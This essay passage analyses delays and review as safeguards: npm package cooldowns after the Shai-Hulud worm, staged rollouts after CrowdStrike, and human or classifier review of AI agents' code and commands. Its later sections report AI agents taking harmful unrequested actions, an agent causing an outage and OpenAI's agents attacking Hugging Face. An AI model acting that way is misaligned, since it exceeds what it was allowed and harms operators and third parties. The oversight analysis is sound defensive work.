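An attack like this is not a feedback loop, because the machines that install the package don't publish anything. The damage grows with the number of installations and stops growing once the registry removes the harmful version.

In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud turned such attacks into a loop. *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), from the American cybersecurity agency CISA, describes the steps. The malware searched a developer's machine for passwords and access tokens, which let programs log in on the developer's behalf. It then logged in to npm as that developer, added its code to the developer's other packages and published them as new versions. If another developer installed one of these versions, the malware could do the same with that developer's packages.

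The gain is the number of other publishers that each infected publisher infects. Suppose each publisher controls three packages, 200 machines install each infected version before npm removes it, and one machine in 300 belongs to another publisher. The gain is then 3 × 200 / 300, or two. If 60 per cent of those machines wait long enough for npm to remove the version first, the gain falls to 0.8 and the worm dies out. If npm removes the version only after the wait ends, the gain is still two and the worm just spreads more slowly.

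Krebs on Security (2025) reported at least 187 infected packages by 16 September, and CISA counted more than 500 a week later. According to *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025), GitHub removed the infected packages, and npm blocked new uploads that contained known traces of the malware. The block broke the loop because an infected developer's machine could no longer publish copies containing those traces.

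The worm returned in November in a version that ran before installation had finished, so even a failed installation could infect a machine. Check Point's *Shai-Hulud 2.0* reports that the attack affected hundreds of packages and more than 25,000 code repositories. Datadog Security Labs estimated that the attackers took data from at least 500 GitHub users. Check Point dates the attack to 21–23 November, but the victims' timelines start early on 24 November UTC, when it was still the 23rd in America.

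| 24 November 2025, UTC | Event |
|---|---|
| 04:11 | Infected PostHog packages become available |
| 05:00 | Infected Postman packages appear |
| 09:30 | PostHog's infected packages are no longer a danger to new users |
| 10:11 | Postman removes 13 of its 17 infected packages |
| 11:30 | The last four Postman packages are gone |
| 18:00 | Last new infection that Datadog observed |
| 20:27 | The worm infects an engineer's machine at Trigger.dev |

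The PostHog times come from a summary by ilert, which runs an incident-response service. The Postman times come from Chehab (2025), *Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm supply-chain attack*. Postman took longer to remove the last four packages because other public packages depended on them.

Trigger.dev's *shai hulud postmortem* gives the clearest case for waiting. A Trigger.dev engineer installed an infected package more than 16 hours after the first infected packages went online. If the attack did begin at 04:11, the version the engineer installed was less than a day old, and a one-day wait would have blocked it. But waiting would not have protected tokens that the worm had already stolen elsewhere. GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) warns that attackers can keep such tokens and start a new campaign weeks or months later.

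### Removal before or after the wait

Developers call this wait a minimum package age or a dependency cooldown. The package manager or update bot ignores any version that has been public for less than, say, seven days and installs the newest version that is old enough. This is an action delay, and whether it protects users depends on how quickly someone else acts against a harmful version.

Suppose 1,000 projects each check for updates once a day, at times spread evenly over the day, and install whatever their rule allows. The table shows how many of them install a harmful version before the registry removes it.

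| Time until removal | No wait | Three-day wait | Seven-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 days | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 10 days | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A seven-day wait protects all 1,000 projects if removing the harmful version takes 12 hours. If removal takes ten days, they all install it during the eighth day. The wait then achieves very little, because malware can copy passwords within seconds and a week's delay hardly reduces the harm.

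### How quickly people found past attacks

In November 2025, William Woodruff, a software security engineer, examined ten prominent attacks from 2024 and 2025 and found that eight were detected less than a week after they began (Nesbitt, 2026, *package managers need to cool down*). He recommended waiting seven days before installing updates, which he estimated would reduce exposure by 80 to 90 per cent (Brockmeier, 2026, *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up*).

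Ten cases are too few for such a precise estimate. Even in a random sample, eight out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 44 to 97 per cent. Woodruff didn't sample at random, but chose well-known attacks, which mostly hit popular packages that many people watch. Lists like his can't include attacks that nobody has found yet, so they contain too many that people found quickly. He also counted attacks rather than infected machines. If the two slow attacks did most of the damage, a week's wait would have prevented much less than 80 per cent of it.

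GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites a larger review of 21 widely reported incidents between 2018 and 2026, in which waiting could have filtered out most of the short-lived harmful versions. The review doubles the sample, but it still consists of attacks that became famous. In one attack in September 2025, npm took roughly two hours to remove harmful versions of chalk, debug and about a dozen other packages, which together have more than two billion downloads a week.

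*A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) shows how hard it is to build a better sample. It reconstructs 12 attacks that used stolen credentials and included 41 harmful releases. The registries no longer offer these releases, so the removal times come from advisories and victims' reports, and some are inferred. The study includes only one or two packages from campaigns such as Shai-Hulud, because counting hundreds of packages from a single worm, all removed by npm within a day, would make almost any waiting time look excellent.

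A more direct test would compare projects that waited with similar projects that did not during the same attack, and there are now enough of both to do this. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, found that 135 of 1,462 popular projects using Dependabot had adopted its optional wait by the end of April 2026. They did not measure whether the wait prevented infections.

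Most of these projects chose seven days, probably more because of their tools than because of how they judged the risk. Of the 75 projects that adopted the wait purely for security, 43 did so after a warning from an automatic checker. The best-known checker, zizmor, which Woodruff wrote, recommends at least seven days. One project set a four-day wait but misspelled the name of the setting, so the wait never took effect.

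### Which tools wait

Renovate, another update bot, introduced the oldest of these waits in 2019. Its reason was that npm lets maintainers withdraw a version within 72 hours, which could break projects that had already switched to that version. In 2025, security became the main reason for waiting. Most of the following details come from Nesbitt.

| Tool | Waiting time |
|---|---|
| npm, Yarn, Bun (JavaScript) | Optional |
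| pnpm (JavaScript) | Optional since September 2025, later reportedly one day by default |
| pip, uv, Poetry (Python) | Optional |
| Bundler (Ruby), Hex (Elixir) | Optional |
| Cargo (Rust) | Experimental |
| Go, Composer (PHP), Dart | Under discussion |
| Dependabot | Three days by default since July 2026 |
| Renovate | Three days for npm packages in its recommended settings |
| Snyk's upgrade proposals | 21 days, which users cannot change |
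| Extensions for the editor VS Code | Two hours by default for automatic updates |

The report of a default in pnpm comes from a forum comment by eranation.

The update bot Dependabot delays only the updates it proposes, so a developer can still type a command and install a version that is ten minutes old. A wait in the package manager would prevent this. The Trigger.dev infection happened on an engineer's own machine, where Dependabot's new default might not have helped. Some waits also count from the wrong date. For GitHub Actions, the scripts that projects use to build and test their code, Dependabot counts from the date of the underlying code change. According to Nesbitt, a version prepared 100 days ago and released yesterday therefore passes a seven-day rule immediately.

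### If everyone waits

One objection is that if everyone waits a week, nobody will discover the fault until the week is over. If detection takes 12 hours of use, people who start on day seven find the fault on day seven and a half. The wait then delays detection by as much as it delays the damage, as in the worked example at the beginning. Paterson raises a moral version of this objection in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*. People who wait rely on others to install harmful versions first, and those others never agreed to be testers.

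Woodruff replied that security companies detect most malware. They inspect new packages soon after publication and have a financial incentive to find malware first, so detection continues even if every ordinary user waits. Maintainers can also notice that somebody has published a version in their name, even if nobody has installed it. Besides, some people will always want the newest version.

This reply is good for malware that resembles earlier malware but weaker for new kinds, because automatic scanners find only what their rules describe, as Datadog Security Labs' *dependency cooldowns* acknowledges. Attackers can also hide harmful code better or delay its effects until most waits have ended. Until recently they had little reason to do so, because so many projects installed updates immediately. Waiting at least forces attackers to keep their code undetected for longer, so insanitybit (2025)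 goes too far in *on dependency cooldowns* by doubting that it is a real solution to malicious packages at all. But waiting may be less effective against attackers who expect it than against the attacks from 2024 and 2025.

Paterson would move the wait to the registry. Each new version would spend a few days in a queue, where scanners and volunteers could inspect it before the public could install it, and the registry would notify every maintainer of the package. Users would not have to configure anything, and a stolen password would be less useful to an attacker. Woodruff agreed that this would be better, but thought it would be hard to take instant publication away from developers who are used to it.

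npm has introduced something related. Since May 2026, maintainers can choose to have each new version held until somebody approves it with a second proof of identity, GitHub reports. This is a review gate rather than a wait, and it should work well against worms that find only a publishing token. In *A Difference Without a Distinction*, the attacker had only such a token in six of the 12 attacks. In the other six the attacker had the maintainer's whole account, and a second proof helps there only if the attacker doesn't control that as well. In June, npm also announced that its next major version would stop packages from running scripts during installation unless the user allows them. Shai-Hulud depended on these scripts, so this change could lower its gain without making anyone wait.

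### Urgent fixes

Waiting also delays repairs. When a maintainer publishes a fix for a security flaw, attackers can study it to learn how to exploit machines that don't have it yet. One reader of Brockmeier's article pointed out that language models make this much faster. Another replied that not every flaw is urgent. If attackers can try only one per cent of vulnerable websites a day, for example, a week's delay exposes about seven per cent of them.

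Some tools therefore exempt security fixes automatically. Dependabot proposes them immediately, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026), and overrides some package managers' own waiting times. With other tools, users have to make the exception themselves. Bundler's users can set the wait to zero when they need a fix immediately, according to Nesbitt, while npm, pnpm and Yarn let users list packages that don't have to wait. Automatic exemptions are more convenient, but an attacker who can get a harmful version treated as a security fix would reach everyone who relies on the exemption at once. A stolen maintainer account is enough to do this if maintainers decide what counts as a security fix. Requiring a public security notice is a considerable deterrent, because the attacker then has to draw attention to the release.

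Hex ends the wait if a project's current version has a security warning or if the maintainer has retired that version. The second condition looks risky, because an attacker with the maintainer's account might retire a good version to make projects install a bad one. Cargo's experimental design avoids general exemptions, so developers who need a new version early must name that exact version. This is more work but harder for an attacker to exploit.

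### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike accidentally caused the largest failure of an urgent update so far. The company sells a security program that runs deep inside Windows and regularly receives small files describing new kinds of attack. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent out a faulty file that made Windows crash. It withdrew the file 78 minutes later, but Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines had already crashed. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed treatment. Many machines crashed again whenever they started, so staff had to repair them one by one.

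CrowdStrike customers could choose to run an older version of the program, but that setting did not apply to files that CrowdStrike treated as urgent. Dependabot exempts security fixes for the same reason. The faulty CrowdStrike file was exempt, and an automatic check had approved it because the check contained an error.

If every customer had waited 24 hours before installing the file, no machine would have crashed during that day, and CrowdStrike would have had no new reason to withdraw it. Unless another test had found the fault, the same machines would have crashed a day later. A scanner can often recognise malware without running it, but this fault became obvious only when real machines used the file.

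In a staged release, a company sends an update to a small group of machines first and continues only if they keep working. If CrowdStrike had started with one per cent of the 8.5 million machines that crashed, it would have seen those 85,000 stop responding within minutes and could have spared the rest. The delay protects the remaining machines because the first group tests the update in the meantime. After the outage, CrowdStrike began to release these files in stages.

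The first group of machines to receive an update has to be large enough to reveal a fault. If an update crashes one machine in 10,000, a group of 1,000 will have no crashes about nine times out of ten, while a group of 85,000 should have eight or nine. The machines also have to run the new code during the test. Knight Capital installed its software in stages and Google released the code behind its June 2025 outage region by region, but in both cases the faulty part did not run until later.

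*Dependency cooldowns are unfair; we should use phased rollouts instead* is a forum discussion of the same method for packages. Registries could more fairly spread the risk that Paterson complains about by picking the first group at random for each release. But one commenter objects that cooldowns mainly give maintainers time to notice stolen credentials, whoever installs first. Phased rollouts also work less well against theft than against crashes, because a machine usually keeps working normally after its passwords are stolen. Scanners and maintainers would still have to find most malware.

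Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, releases updates to some users early and makes the rest wait much longer. A new package version first goes to the unstable branch, which some people choose to use, and moves to the testing branch after two to ten days if no serious problem appears. The stable branch, which most servers use, changes through a separate and much slower process. In early 2024, this slower process protected stable users from a backdoor in XZ, a widely used compression package. The backdoor went undetected for about five weeks, so a seven-day wait would not have stopped it, and it reached the testing branch. Andres Freund, an engineer who was running unstable, found it when he investigated why logins had become half a second slower.

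## Human review of AI-written code and AI agents' actions

A waiting period for updates gives other people a chance to find faults after release. Most software companies also have a second developer read each change before release to look for faults. Reviewers could keep up when people wrote all the code, because writing a change usually took longer than reading it. AI agents can now propose changes faster than people can read them. Many agents also ask for permission before they run commands on a developer's computer, which can mean dozens or hundreds of requests a day.

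Faulty code can form a feedback loop because an AI agent reads existing code before adding to it, and may copy its mistakes or build on them. Reviewers can stop this loop if they catch enough faulty changes, but they have to keep up with the agents.

### 120 changes a day and time for 40

Suppose agents propose 120 changes a day and reviewers can properly check 40. After five days, 400 changes are waiting, so a new change waits ten days for review. The wait grows by two days every day and reaches 60 days after a month. Even with twice as many reviewers, the queue would grow by 40 changes a day.

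The reviewers therefore have to reject the surplus, let it wait, or review less closely. To compare these choices, suppose each faulty change that takes effect leads to 1.5 more faulty proposals, and a proper check catches half of faulty changes.

| What happens to the surplus | Wait after 30 days | Faulty changes that take effect | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers refuse it | None | 17% | 0.25 |
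| It waits | 60 days | 50% | 0.75 |
| Reviewers approve it unread | None | 83% | 1.25 |

Refusing the surplus changes works like a rate limit. It also lowers the gain, because a faulty change that never takes effect can't lead to others. But it also rejects two-thirds of the good changes, and it achieves nothing if the agents resubmit the refused changes the next day.

If the surplus waits, no change takes effect without a check and the loop dies out. But repairs wait in the same queue, so the correction delay grows too. The surrounding code also keeps changing, so a reviewer's objection to a 60-day-old proposal may no longer apply. Such late checks could even destabilise the groups of language models described earlier. Urgent repairs could skip the queue, but somebody would have to decide which repairs are urgent.

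Approving the surplus changes without reading them is the only choice in the table that lets the loop grow. It is also the hardest to notice, because no changes wait for review and the number of finished changes triples. The result is the same if reviewers glance at all 120 changes and so catch only a sixth of the faults instead of half.

### A company that doubled its output

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed a software company through such an increase. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set engineers a goal of doubling their completed pull requests within a year with the help of AI. A pull request is a proposed code change, and merging it makes it part of the main program. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. It compared each developer's output before and after they started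 using AI tools, with colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months as a control group.

The average active developer's monthly pull requests more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, about 90 per cent of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written changes. The researchers' main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46 and that trends across the company caused the rest of the rise. But developers chose when to adopt the tools, and two stricter methods put the average effect at only 14 and 18 per cent, neither statistically significant at the five per cent level. Reviewers had to deal with the whole increase, however much of it AI caused.

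The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times. Automated reviewers, AI programs that comment on code, took over much of the reviewing.

| Share of pull requests with | At first | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

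The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Across the company, if the percentages and the growth figures start from the same period, the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose about 1.7-fold. The number of reviewers rose almost as much, so careful review per person barely increased even though there was far more to review. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

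Waiting times show that the company at first mostly let the surplus wait, and later let much of it through with an automated check. Before the increase, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a written human comment took at least 63 hours from the first piece of code to the final decision. This figure peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. The same measure for all pull requests peaked at 66 hours and then fell, because more and more of them bypassed careful human review.

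Reviewers did not check AI-written changes less thoroughly than other changes. When He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, the AI-written ones were as likely to get a human review and received about nine per cent more human comments. They also took about 20 per cent longer to go from first review to decision. Review became less thorough for all changes, probably because reviewers had too much to read rather than because they trusted AI too much.

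Finishing more code also doesn't necessarily lead to more finished software, and He and colleagues could not count how many new features reached customers because they had no release records. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which gave reviewers more to read each time.

### What a flat revert rate can hide

The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo merged changes, fell slightly. One might expect it to have risen if weaker review had let many more faults through. The share of proposals that developers merged stayed fairly steady, at 91 per cent before the increase and 85 per cent at the end. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say that it can't rule out other drawbacks. That is a fair reading, because neither figure measures how many faults review catches.

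People revert a change only if they notice a fault and trace it to that change. Suppose 40 of 1,000 proposed changes are faulty. Reviewers catch 20, and people later notice and undo ten of the others. If reviewers then stop catching anything, all 40 take effect. Because fewer people have read the code, developers might later notice and undo only a quarter of the faults, which is again ten. The revert rate is about one per cent in both cases, but hidden faults rise from ten to 30.

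The number of reverts can also grow while the revert rate stays flat. If reverts remain at one per cent of changes and the number of changes grows 3.1 times, developers have to undo 3.1 times as many changes.

Developers often repair a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one. He and colleagues estimate that AI use multiplied bug fixes per developer by 2.6 and pull requests of all kinds by 1.8. This could mean that new code had more faults, or that AI helped people fix old ones. To find out, the researchers checked what developers did in the week after merging a change. Developers whose changes were AI-written were 5.3 percentage points more likely than others to open a bug fix in the same repository, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general rather than just with repairs. The test misses repairs by a developer's colleagues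 and faults that took longer than two weeks to appear.

A flat revert rate may also mean that the automated reviewers caught as many faults as people used to, or that the human reviewers never caught many. Planting known faults in some pull requests would help distinguish these possibilities.

### Approving by habit

Anthropic has run a test of this kind on people who approve an agent's commands. Its coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask the user by default before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, these requests lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests.

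That figure alone does not show that users are careless. If an agent makes 1,000 requests and ten are dangerous, a careful user might reject 30, including all ten. A user who rejects 30 at random would probably stop none or one of the dangerous requests, but both users would have approved 97 per cent. A low approval rate would not prove careful review either, since the agent may often suggest useless commands.

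In the test, 1,053 paid participants worked on coding tasks in an artificial environment. At some point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if the participant approved it. Only 143 participants, or 13.6 per cent, rejected the command. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its classifier, a program that judges each action before the agent carries it out, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89 per cent.

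| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Participant rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Participant approved it | 800 | 110 |

Asking a person to check every command the classifier allowed would have stopped only six more, raising the share stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. People caught about five per cent of the commands the classifier missed, compared with 13.6 per cent overall. The commands the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to catch too, so the second check added less than it would have if people's errors were independent of the classifier's.

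People also rejected fewer of the dangerous commands as they answered more requests, from about 17 per cent early in a session to about five per cent after 50 or more earlier requests. This fits approval fatigue, although participants who worked through requests fastest may also have been less careful from the start. Reducing the number of requests would probably not be enough, because even fresh participants missed more than four-fifths of the dangerous commands.

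Anthropic was arguing for its own product, and the test supports its August 2026 decision to make the classifier the default for new sessions on several plans. The participants had no code or data of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful than real users. A classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100 per cent, and the published comparison doesn't include how many harmless commands this one blocked. At Gusto, an Anthropic customer, the classifier blocked something in about ten per cent of sessions.

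Evidence from real use points the same way but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the classifier. A language model graded the harm. Users had also chosen the mode themselves, so the two groups may have done different kinds of work.

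Many users had already stopped approving commands one by one. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had created rules that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Permission checks offer no protection if users find them so annoying that they switch them off. Comparing the classifier with a perfectly attentive user would therefore be misleading, because many users do not check commands at all.

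Removing these interruptions also creates more code to review. According to Anthropic, team and business customers who use the classifier complete about 25 per cent more pull requests, and someone has to review the extra ones or decide not to.

### Amazon's reported sign-off rule

Some companies have deliberately added friction after accidents. In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping website had four severe incidents within a week. In one of them, customers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for about six hours (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). The Financial Times reported that an internal document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that somebody deleted this reference before a meeting about the outages.

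The newspaper also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes, a plan that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, described in an email (Rogelberg, 2026, *Proceed with caution*).

In its public reply, Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools and says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code. One incident involved an AI tool. An engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon attributes the outage to a user error that its systems allowed to spread further than they should have.

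Amazon does seem to have slowed some changes down. NDTV describes a 90-day safety programme for about 335 systems whose failure can directly affect customers, and cites Business Insider's report of a document in which Treadwell announced "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the shop. This need not contradict Amazon's denial, because a rule can require extra checks on important systems regardless of who or what wrote the change.

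That would also be the better rule, because in the incident Amazon describes, a person acted on bad advice, and a check only on AI-written code would have missed the mistake. A reviewer who knew the wiki was out of date might have caught it, but a senior engineer without that knowledge would have had little advantage over the junior one.

Senior reviewers also have limited time. Suppose a senior engineer has to approve changes from six colleagues, who each make five a day with the help of AI. At 15 minutes per change, the reviews would take seven and a half hours, almost the whole working day. The engineer would soon face the same choices as the reviewers in the first example. Requiring senior approval only for changes to the most important systems might reduce the workload to what one person can manage.

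Amazon's cloud business introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems after an outage of one of its services in December 2025, The Stack reports. A senior employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let an AI agent resolve a problem without intervention. Amazon blamed an engineer's overly broad access rights, which an agent or a person could have misused. If Amazon is right, narrower access rights would have prevented the outage without any review.

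Neither measure has a published before-and-after comparison of outages. Briefly's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*, an extract from The Register, notes that Amazon provided no data for an independent analysis of the causes. Even a before-and-after count would be weak evidence, because four severe incidents in a week is presumably unusual for Amazon, and the following weeks would probably have been calmer without any new rule. Comparing the 335 systems with similar ones outside the programme would be more informative, especially if Amazon also counted how many urgent repairs the extra checks delayed.

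### curl and the flood of bug reports

Open-source projects often have only a few volunteers to review what strangers submit. The project behind curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, began paying people for reports of security flaws in 2019. AI tools later made it easy to write convincing reports of flaws that did not exist. *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025), by curl's creator, Daniel Stenberg, describes how these reports exhausted the team. Stenberg had threatened in May 2025 to ban people who sent them, but the reports kept coming, according to *cURL Gets Rid of Its Bug Bounty Program Over AI Slop Overrun* (It's FOSS, 2026).

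The cURL project stopped paying for bug reports at the end of January 2026. According to its notice, reproduced in Neowin's *Beloved tool, cURL is shutting down its bug bounty*, it also won't help researchers get rewards from anyone else. In his announcement, quoted in LWN's *Stenberg*, Stenberg complained that false reports could take a long time to disprove and that some senders argued at length that their supposed discoveries were real.

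The problem was that reports took much less time to write than to check. Suppose a sender can produce a report in five minutes and one in 100 earns $500. The sender then makes $60 an hour on average. If each report takes the maintainers an hour to check, they spend 100 hours checking for every reward they pay. Ending the rewards removes the sender's income, so it should reduce the number of reports. A waiting time would not have helped, because the maintainers would still have had to check the same false reports ten days later.

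This also removes the reward for careful researchers, who may spend days on a single flaw. A ban on all AI-assisted reports would have done more harm. Stenberg knows of more than a hundred good ones that led to corrections, according to a news report quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. Filtering reports automatically also has risks. One problem listed in Stenberg's slides, *Open Source Security in spite of AI* (2026), is AI tools that dismiss valid reports.

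The threat of a ban provides the clearest before-and-after result, which was disappointing but not surprising if banned senders can open new accounts within minutes. Judging the effect of ending the rewards would require monthly counts of true and false reports from before and after January 2026. If both fell by half, the maintainers would have more time for each report but would learn of fewer real flaws. Even these counts would be hard to interpret, because better AI tools may have changed the quality of reports in the same months.

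### The timing of two incidents in 2026

A gate can stop an action before it takes effect, while monitoring can only shorten the harm afterwards. Both were used in runs at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. A maintainer refused harmful code before it could do anything, and staff isolated the machines within an hour of detecting unusual transfers. The full correction delay also includes the time the transfers went unnoticed.

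Tracing an incident can take longer than the incident itself. The attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026. OpenAI traced the activity to its own agents on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. If staff had waited until then to press an emergency stop, it would have been too late, even if the stop worked instantly.

Slower agents would have given OpenAI more time, but extra time helps only if somebody is looking for the problem. If the agents had taken three times as long, the same attack would have lasted about nine days and ended on 19 July, still a day before OpenAI traced it. The dates alone can't show whether a slower attack would have been easier to trace while it was going on, or harder because it caused fewer alarms.

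### Reviewing only what cannot be undone

If reviewers can't check everything, they can concentrate on actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting data without a backup, publishing a package or sending money. Suppose 12 of the 120 daily changes can't be undone. If reviewers pick 40 changes at random, they properly check about four of the 12. If a filter reliably identifies all 12, they can check every one and still have time for 28 others.

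The filter doesn't have to be perfect. If it finds nine of the 12 and wrongly flags a quarter of the 108 reversible changes, reviewers get 36 changes a day, which they can manage. If it is too cautious and flags 40 per cent of the reversible changes, they get about 52 and the queue starts growing again.

Anthropic's test suggests that sending people fewer requests is not enough, since participants missed most of the dangerous commands even at the start of a session. What reviewers are shown also matters. Users of Claude Code reject only three per cent of requests to run a command but 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval. They may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach, but the difference suggests that they read plans more closely. A request to delete data could state in one line how many records will disappear and whether a backup exists. A similarly clear summary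 would also have helped the Citigroup trader who clicked past 711 warnings.

The check also has to happen before the action. In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to watch groups of agents and raise an alarm at the first error that would make the whole task fail. In their tests, it located such errors better than much larger models did. But it judges each step only after seeing the agent's action and its result. Its alarm can stop other agents from building on a mistake, but it comes too late if the mistake was deleting a database. Anthropic's classifier judges an action before the agent carries it out, and in one case inside the company it flagged commands that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of processors.

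Whether an action is reversible also depends on how soon somebody notices the damage. Undoing a faulty change to a shopping website doesn't recover six hours of lost sales, and somebody may copy a published password even if engineers withdraw it within a minute. A filter should therefore also send changes to human reviewers if they could do a lot of damage before anyone could undo them. Anthropic similarly advises users to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves, even with the classifier switched on.

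Selective review prevents some of the worst single accidents but may leave the feedback loop running. In the example, reviewers have time to check 28 of the 108 reversible changes, about a quarter. If they catch half of the faults in those, they remove 13 per cent of all faults, which lowers a gain of 1.5 to about 1.3. The gain is still above 1, so small faults would keep multiplying even though a person checks every irreversible action.

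Reviewing everything would be better in this respect, but only if the team has enough time to do it properly. Otherwise, the team needs an automated check on the remaining changes. If that check caught 30 per cent of the faults, including 30 per cent of those that people missed, the gain would fall to about 0.9 and the loop would die out. The 28 human checks would still help the team find out whether the automated check catches that many.
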